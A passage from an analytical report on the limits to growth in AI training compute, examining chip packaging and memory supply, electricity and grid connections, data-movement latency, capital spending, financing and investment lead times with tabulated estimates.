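| OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute | 12.5% | 100% | 8× | 3.0 |

The combined gain is about 480-fold, or nearly nine doublings, and taking compute away from users as well would add a little more. No company could come close to this, since it would have to own every AI chip in the world, run them all perfectly and do no experiments. Even nine doublings would last less than four years at the current pace of one every 5.2 months.

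That leaves spending and performance per dollar. If performance per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, then for training compute to grow tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the cost of the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 6.7 a year instead of 3.5. For the growth rate to keep rising, investors would have to increase funding faster every year, and suppliers of chips and power would have to expand faster too.

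### When every doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose that compute doubles in six months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 5.4 months, the third 4.9, and the sixteenth about five and a half weeks. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

An endless series of doublings fits into five years. A smooth curve through them is

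*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × (1 − *t*/60)^(−6.58)

with *t* in months. It has a finite-time singularity at month 60, like the power function that Nagy and colleagues fitted to older technologies. Gentler acceleration only postpones the date. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the singularity would come after ten years, and with 1% it would come after fifty.

Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite at every date. Its doubling times keep shrinking towards zero, but each shrinks by a smaller percentage than the last, and their sum grows without limit.

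In practice, money runs out well before month 60. The table starts with a computing system that costs $10 billion today and assumes that performance per dollar doubles every two years. It compares a constant six-month doubling time for compute with one that shortens by 10% after each doubling.

| Month | Compute, constant doublings | Compute, shortening doublings | Cost, constant doublings | Cost, shortening doublings |
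|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4× | 4.3× | $28 billion | $31 billion |
| 24 | 16× | 29× | $80 billion | $144 billion |
| 36 | 64× | 415× | $226 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 48 | 256× | 40,000× | $640 billion | $100 trillion |

After four years, the accelerating path needs a system that costs about $100 trillion, close to the yearly output of the world economy. That figure assumes performance per dollar improves fourfold over the four years. At the measured rate of 49% a year, it would improve 4.9-fold, and the system would still cost about $80 trillion. For the system to cost $640 billion, as it does on the constant path, performance per dollar would have to improve about 620-fold, or fivefold every year.

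The two paths are hard to tell apart while acceleration is still affordable. They differ by 8% after a year and by a factor of 1.8 after two. Both differences are smaller than the error in even a "confident" estimate of one model's training compute. By the third year the gap is more than sixfold, but the system costs $1.5 trillion.

A developer could raise the bounded factors by using a system more fully, and so reach the same training compute with less hardware. But even somehow achieving the whole 480-fold gain would delay the $100 trillion bill by only about seven and a half months.

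## Can chips, memory and electricity keep up?

Even a developer with unlimited money depends on how fast the suppliers of chips, memory and electricity can expand. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI concluded that suppliers could probably support this growth. Several of its assumptions can now be checked against data from 2025 and 2026.

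### The 2024 forecast

For each bottleneck, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030 from companies' plans and past growth, estimated how much one developer could devote to a single training run, and converted that amount into FLOP. It assumed the run would last two to nine months and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

| Bottleneck | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
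| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data between chips | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 1,700 watts with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 GW. Epoch AI expected US data centres to have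 about 30 GW for AI, of which one company could put about 8 GW into one run, only slightly more than the run would need.

The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grew about 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Fivefold annual growth would bring it to about 9 × 10²⁹, Epoch AI's median estimate of what chip manufacturing could support. Tenfold annual growth would bring it to 1.7 × 10³¹, well above the top of Epoch AI's ranges for both power and chips. Acceleration to tenfold growth would therefore exceed the limits even in a forecast that favours continued exponential growth.

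What a bottleneck does to growth depends on what it limits. If it caps the level of compute, growth stops there. If it caps the growth rate, compute can keep growing exponentially but its doubling times cannot keep shrinking. A fixed delay only postpones growth, but one that keeps lengthening also slows it. If chips wait a time *L* before they start work, operating compute grows at the rate

*g* × (1 − *L*′)

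where *g* is the growth rate of the chips delivered and *L*′ is the rate at which the wait lengthens. Suppose the total delivered grows 2.5-fold a year and the wait lengthens by three months every year. Then *L*′ is 0.25, and operating compute grows only about twofold a year.

### Logic, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines parts from three production lines, each with its own limits. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Manufacturers make them on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced logic dies, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

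High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to the logic chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM. Advanced packaging joins the memory and logic, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Since a chip needs all three, the scarcest one sets the output:

chips = min(logic / logic per chip, packaging / packaging per chip, memory / memory per chip)

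Doubling the supply of logic and packaging doesn't increase chip output if memory is already short. The scarcest input has changed over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). From late 2024 to early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity, and memory ran short. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM makers have since effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

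Logic was less scarce because phones, PCs and other products used most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90% of packaging and HBM by value. They could therefore get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but packaging and HBM had few other buyers left to outbid. Taking over the rest of the logic supply would be a one-time gain that gave them about eight times as much.

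That reserve is already shrinking. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of both packaging and its most advanced logic capacity. Epoch AI had expected logic to tighten, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3nm process, which other customers also want. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had told investors about the packaging shortage two months earlier (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC is also considering raising the price of CoWoS packaging by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

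Broadcom doubled its quarterly shipments of TPU compute despite these shortages. One supplier can grow this fast if TSMC gives it more capacity or if it has parts in stock, even when the whole industry cannot. Chen describes TSMC reallocating capacity as large customers changed their orders, with Amazon's chip division getting more of the 3nm supply. Broadcom's growth is therefore poor evidence that total chip supply can double in a quarter.

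Demand would absorb more chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% that year. A month later, Bogaart and colleagues summarised estimates suggesting that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### How fast can the factories expand?

Packaging capacity shows how production can accelerate while its relative growth rate falls. The first three rows below use the midpoints of the ranges in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data. The figures for the end of 2026 and for 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes Taiwanese reporting. The 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which reports market talk of "at least" 200,000.

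| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | | |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 23,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 32,500 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 60,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 70,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 60,000 | 1.3× |

TSMC adds more capacity each year until 2027, but each increase is a smaller fraction of its existing capacity. Estimates for 2026 differ. Epoch AI's range for the end of that year is 90,000 to 110,000, which would mean capacity grows about 1.4-fold in 2026, with more growth left for later years.

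If packaging capacity doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, it grows about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Together, these rates would make the amount of compute added each year grow about 2.3-fold annually, slightly below the current 2.5-fold. This assumes that new chips take up no more packaging area than old ones and that chips keep improving at the same pace. Some of the past improvement came from switching to less precise arithmetic, which leaves little room for further gains. Other packaging companies could add capacity. Chip designers have begun to look to Amkor and UMC, and Intel offers a competing process.

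These figures are still better than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. TSMC then planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would have given about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but it reached about 70,000. Epoch AI also expected leading-edge logic wafer production to grow by 5% to 20% a year. It later estimated from TSMC's revenue that production for the 3nm and 5nm families rose 53%, from about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. Errors in the assumed wafer price could account for some of that increase, but probably not most of it.

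Memory is harder to judge because most figures are in dollars. The HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Over the same two years, memory rose from 52% to 63% of what the four designers spent on chip components, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips carry more memory, so the same supply of HBM is enough for fewer chips. Makers can convert some production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but that leaves too little ordinary memory for phones, cars and games consoles, as happened in 2025.

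Chip manufacturing therefore limits the growth rate of compute more than its level. Epoch AI's median forecast was for a training run in 2030 using 100 million H100-equivalents. If that is about a quarter of the world's chips, as Epoch assumed, the total stock must reach about 400 million. Companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. Annual sales growth of less than 1.7-fold would be enough to reach the total by the end of 2030. Sales growth could therefore slow considerably and still support a run of the forecast size. But shorter and shorter doubling times would require factories to expand by a larger percentage every year, and TSMC's reported plans show its percentage growth slowing.

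The leading laboratories can postpone this limit by taking a rising share of the world's chips, but only for a few years. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

### Power is chips times watts

A data centre's power demand is the number of chips multiplied by the watts each one needs, including servers and cooling. Counting in H100-equivalents makes gains in efficiency visible, because a newer chip supplies several H100-equivalents for less than several times the power. OpenAI has published its total capacity for three years:

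| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents, estimated | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1,100 |

Epoch AI calculated the H100-equivalents from the power and the chips that OpenAI probably used, so the last column reflects the chips' specifications and is not an independent measurement of efficiency.

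The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025 would need about 18 GW at 1,100 watts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives over 10 GW for 15 million, or about 670 watts each. That figure probably leaves out much of the supporting equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide total at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State.

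Power demand grows more slowly than compute because chips keep getting more efficient:

*g*_power = *g*_compute − *g*_efficiency

Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is better than the 28% assumed in the 2024 forecast. The next table divides three rates of compute growth by 1.4. Its last column starts from 18 GW and shows how long AI would take to use as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025. That was 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, or about 3,300 GW on average. (The IEA, or International Energy Agency, is an intergovernmental body.)

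| Compute growth per year | Power growth per year | Doubling time of power | Time to reach world electricity use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.8× | 14 months | 9 years |
| 3.3× | 2.4× | 10 months | 6 years |
| 10× | 7.1× | 4 months | 2.6 years |

The figures in the last column, which nobody expects to come true, show that even steady exponential growth in compute has to slow down within about a decade unless efficiency improves much faster or the world generates far more electricity. Because efficiency has improved at a fairly constant rate, any increase in the growth rate of compute raises the growth rate of power use by about the same amount.

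### The IEA's forecast against the laboratories' plans

The IEA expects much slower growth than any row of that table shows. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple, which means growing about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency also improves 1.4-fold a year, AI compute could grow about 1.7-fold a year.

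The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year and AI-focused ones 50% more, while the world's total use rose by 3%. Even the 50% looks low beside Epoch AI's estimate that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which should have roughly doubled the power it needs. The IEA's satellite tracking found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months, or about doubled each year. Electricity use grew more slowly partly because owners fill new buildings gradually, so capacity can double before consumption does. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres also includes older sites that grow more slowly, and some of the chips in Epoch AI's count were not yet running.

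Companies plan to expand much further. The 2024 forecast implied that the largest company would have about 10 GW for AI in 2030, but OpenAI internally expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has arranged financing partners for more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Drawing 20 GW continuously would use 175 TWh a year, more than a third of the increase in electricity use that the IEA expects from all the world's data centres by 2030.

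Either some of these plans will slip or the IEA's central projection is too low. The IEA leans towards the first. It says that shortages of energy equipment and chips have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, despite the surge in investment, and that not all projects will be completed. Its slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) call these obstacles "real-world speed bumps". But the IEA also sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand, in which case the present bottlenecks would mainly delay growth.

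### Getting electricity to the site

The difficulty in powering data centres is getting a large, reliable supply of electricity to one place soon enough, rather than a global shortage. The IEA expects global consumption to rise by about 1,050 TWh a year from 2025 to 2027, while its outlook for data centres has their consumption rising by about 93 TWh a year.

Power plants cost much less than the chips they run, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the plant. In 2024, Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant at $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that draw one kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch expected the cost of power relative to chips to double by 2030, but the watts needed per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat.

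Spending more does much less to shorten the wait for a grid connection. In the same 2024 study, Epoch AI reported that new power plants in the United States had recently waited five years on average to connect. A transmission line took about ten years, and a new transformer, which changes the voltage, took up to two. Developers could build gas or solar plants in under two years but then had to join the queue. A constant wait only delays compute, but if more projects join the queue each year than the grid can connect, the wait lengthens and compute's growth rate also falls.

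Many US developers are trying to avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers cannot keep up. Turbine production therefore limits how fast on-site power can grow, just as chip production limits the supply of chips. An on-site plant also has no grid as backup, so its owner must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. The IEA found signs of land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the planned US projects, and it doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster than waiting for the grid. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030.

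An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which makes it harder still to connect to the grid. Operators need batteries to smooth these swings. Batteries can also let a site agree to draw less from the grid when supplies are tight, which may get it connected sooner because the grid operator can postpone some upgrades.

Electricity does cap compute at a single location. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that a local network was unlikely to provide more than 10 GW for one run, since that was close to the projected combined capacity of all data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest US hub. The industry was still far below that in mid-2026, when the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW of capacity for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. If the largest sites keep doubling their compute every seven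 months and efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the largest site would pass 5 GW in 2028.

New Carlisle is already large enough for a much bigger training run than any known so far. If each H100-equivalent there did a third of a petaFLOP of useful work per second for 8.6 months, the site would complete about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than five times the estimate for Astra. A lack of power at one site therefore cannot explain why Astra fell below the old trend.

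### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Even with enough chips and power for a giant training run, the chips may not work together efficiently, because they must exchange results throughout the run. The more finely engineers divide the work, the more of its time each chip spends moving data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, based on research by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates where this becomes a serious problem.

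Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, large tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *d* rows and *d* columns takes about 2*d*³ operations, but the chip reads and writes only about 3*d*² numbers. That is 2,000 operations for every number moved when *d* is 3,000, but only 200 when *d* is 300. As engineers split the matrices into smaller pieces to share them among more chips, each chip's arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it moves to and from memory, until the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

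Traffic between chips grows as well. Engineers can give chips different examples, different layers of the model, or different pieces of the same matrix. They usually combine these methods to keep the traffic down. Falcon-180B's training run, for example, divided the examples 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, across 4,096 chips.

Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of a three-month training run on 2024 hardware starts to drop substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs are possible, but each extra chip contributes less. The H100 reaches that point at a smaller scale than the older A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and connections did.

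A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum time that a signal takes to pass between chips. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train a model with *N* parameters on 20*N* tokens. If the model processes a batch of *B* tokens in each training step, it needs 20*N*/*B* steps. In each step, data pass through all *n* layers forwards and then backwards, and the chips must exchange results four times per layer. If each exchange takes at least a time *τ* and the whole run lasts a time *T*, then

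(20*N* / *B*) × 4*nτ* ≤ *T*

and therefore

*N* ≤ *TB* / (80*nτ*)

Epoch AI assumed a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The largest possible model then has about 400 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with *N* parameters takes about 120*N*² operations. For the largest model, that is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips can't raise this limit, because it doesn't depend on the number of chips. But the largest *N* is proportional to the length of the run, so a run three times as long could use nine times as much compute if nothing else changed.

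Larger batches would help with both problems, since they give the chips more work to do between exchanges. Beyond a certain size, though, enlarging the batch adds little to what the model learns per step. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows exactly where that point lies for the largest models. For its main estimate, Epoch AI assumes that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found faster growth, close to the square root of the amount of training data. If that holds at larger scales, the drop in efficiency starts at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times higher than in Epoch AI's main estimate.

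Astra's estimated compute is about a twentieth of the lower threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold yearly growth would reach that threshold in just under two years, and tenfold growth in about 16 months. Data movement limits the size of a single run, though better methods and hardware can raise the limit. It does not limit the total compute stock in the same way, because separate experiments, and copies of a model that answer different users, do not have to wait for one another.

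Training across several sites gets around local limits on power. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites exchange updates only once per step, which limits the delay caused by distance. Epoch AI gives the example of an 11,000 km loop of fibre-optic cable connecting data centres across the United States. Two trips around it take about 0.11 seconds, which allows around 240 million steps in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

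The volume of data limits training across multiple sites more than distance does. The updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds to pass through a single 2024 network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More switches and cable would raise that limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, so the basic method works. Multi-site training lets a developer combine the power supplies of many regions, but the sites still share one batch, and dividing it among too many chips uses them inefficiently wherever they are.

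### The thermodynamic floor

Physics also sets a minimum for the energy that computing uses. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*k*_B*T* ln 2

of heat, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, without counting cooling or other equipment. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use about 120,000 times the minimum. At the current improvement of 40% a year, chips would take about 35 years to get there, and designs that avoid erasing information could in principle go lower. Memory factories, packaging lines and grid connections will limit the growth of compute long before thermodynamics does.

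## Can investment and construction keep up?

Suppliers of chips, memory and power expand only if someone pays them to, usually long before the new capacity brings in any revenue. Rising budgets also account for most of the recent growth in training compute.

Let *B* be yearly spending on AI compute, *Y* the output of the world economy and *q* the share of output that goes to compute. Then *B* = *qY*, and the growth rates add:

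*g*_B = *g*_q + *g*_Y

World output grows by only a few per cent a year, so AI spending can grow by 70% a year only if its share of output rises almost as fast. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. From 1%, the share can double at most 6.6 times. If spending kept growing by 70% a year and the world economy by 3%, AI spending would take up a tenth of world output in less than five years and all of it in about nine.

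Spending growth therefore has to slow well within a decade, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Compute growth would then fall towards the growth rate of the economy plus the rate at which performance per dollar improves (49% a year by the latest estimate). Accelerating compute growth would bring the slowdown sooner, because it would use up the same few doublings faster.

### What the companies spend

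Capital spending, or capex, pays for long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on such assets in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this spending does not buy computing power directly. About 65% of Google's technical investment that quarter went to servers and networking, and the rest went to data centres.

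Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data-centre customers in the quarter that ended in October. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

| Spending or revenue | Latest figure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
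|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies | over $210 billion a quarter | 1.8× | 14 months |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion a quarter | 2.1× | 11 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | about $50 billion a year | 3× | 8 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | nearly $10 billion a quarter | 4× | 6 months |

These rows overlap. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, its rent helps cover Amazon's capex, part of which may have gone to Nvidia. The two labs' faster growth reflects their rising share of the world's chips.

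Capex shows no clear sign of a rising growth rate. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they now expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which is growth of 1.7 times a year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would slow growth to 1.4 times a year. Keeping up the recent pace would take about $1.25 trillion. The companies have promised only that spending will rise "significantly" or "meaningfully", so growth may or may not slow in 2027.

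In August, Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead, of about 70% revenue growth in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). By December the forecast was 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that the August forecast reflected the supply Nvidia could secure, not the demand it saw. If buyers also get 49% more performance per dollar, revenue growth of 75% would make the compute that Nvidia sells grow about 2.6-fold. Total compute additions already grow about 2.5-fold a year, so the largest supplier is in effect forecasting that growth will continue at about its current rate.

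### Who pays for it

The cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, with plenty left over. In the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier. Reaching $1 trillion of capex in 2027 would take about $270 billion more than in 2026. Most of that increase would have to come from higher profits, loans or new shares. CTech reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, is already selling $80 billion of shares to help pay for AI infrastructure.

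Not all shareholders have been patient. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, and Amazon's shares fell about 7%, as Chittum (2026) describes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft's shares rose. AI spending was only part of the reason for the falls, since Alphabet and Amazon had both missed analysts' expectations.

Revenue from AI gives investors a better reason to continue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, combined the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, expressed as a yearly rate:

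| Date | Combined revenue, yearly rate | Growth since the previous date, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

The relative growth rate does rise here, which no consistent series for frontier compute shows. The cause may be temporary. Coding agents became good enough for a lot of paid work in late 2025. You and Bye compare the surge that followed with the one after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in one year and threefold in the next. They also note signs of a slowdown within 2026, as the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

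Later results support this. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the $65 billion annual rate it had reportedly reached by the end of July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company also returned to an operating loss.

Laboratories can spend more than they earn if lenders believe in their future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, backs $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that portion but wanted 8.5%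 on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not back and which is repaid last. Other companies borrowed about $15 billion to build five data centres, and Google covers part of the loss if their tenant stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to limit frontier compute. The case shows that lenders will back a young company on a large scale, but it comes from a boom in which Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold in about half a year. The guarantees also concentrate the risk, because if demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose sales and have to honour its guarantee at the same time. Fifty billion dollars is also small compared with Anthropic's total compute commitments, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts at $895.4 billion. That is thirteen years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter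 rate.

### The lead-time argument

Large projects take longer than small ones, even when investors are willing. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a piece for Epoch AI that these longer lead times alone would slow compute growth.

Edelman and Ho start from uncertainty about returns. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre used nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times as large would cost at least $10 trillion. Investors who paid for it all at once could lose nearly everything if they had overestimated the returns. They would lose far less if they expanded tenfold, saw what customers paid and then decided whether to continue. Edelman and Ho therefore expect compute to grow in stages. They cite the disbelief that met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

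The second part of the argument is that each stage has a longer lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and using it. Larger budgets run into slower obstacles:

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
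| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times rise by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises by four or five years. A customer can reserve about a thousand chips from a cloud company within days, while Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its clusters. The lithography machines for a factory upgrade take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and then it takes more time to install them and get good output. TSMC's Arizona factory took about three years to build, and permits can add to the construction time.

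Edelman and Ho then apply this to OpenAI, which they estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

A simple model gives nearly the same dates. Suppose a 2.2-fold expansion takes one year now, two years when compute is ten times as large and three when it is a hundred times as large. If *x* is the number of factors of ten gained since the start, then

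d*x*/d*t* = 0.342 / (1 + *x*)

where 0.342 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.2. The solution is

*x* = √(1 + 0.685*t*) − 1

with *t* in years. Growth starts at 2.2 times a year, falls to about 1.5 times after the first factor of ten and to 1.3 times after the second. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about ten years, compared with a little over five at a constant rate.

Most of that delay comes from waiting for results. If investors started each stage without waiting to see how well the last one paid off, each tenfold increase would take one extra year, and OpenAI would have its trillion-dollar cluster around 2032. The assumption that investors wait therefore matters more than the construction times in the table.

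Edelman and Ho raise this weakness. Better benchmarks, or scaling laws that predict economic value, might let investors judge a project before it earns anything. Construction can also be faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could expedite projects, and automated construction might eventually help. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but say a tenfold expansion might add as little as four months to the lead time.

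### What 2026 shows about lead times

The starting rate of 2.2 already looks too low. Edelman and Ho took it from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion a year later. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 is about triple the 2025 figure. The table below shows when the simple model reaches the trillion-dollar cluster at each rate, starting from $15 billion in mid-2025.

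| Growth at the start | No added lead time | Four months per factor of ten | One year per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× a year | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3× a year | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |

The faster start brings the date forward by about three years in the last column, but growth still slows.

Laboratories have also avoided the lead times in the table by renting, which the table treats as an option only for projects under $30 million. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction because xAI had already built the capacity. A laboratory can keep growing this way while other companies have chips to spare, but renting doesn't add to the world's stock of compute. Longer lead times should therefore slow the growth of that stock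 first, and the growth of the laboratories only once they hold most of it. The compute used in training runs could keep growing a little longer still. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep up fivefold growth for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

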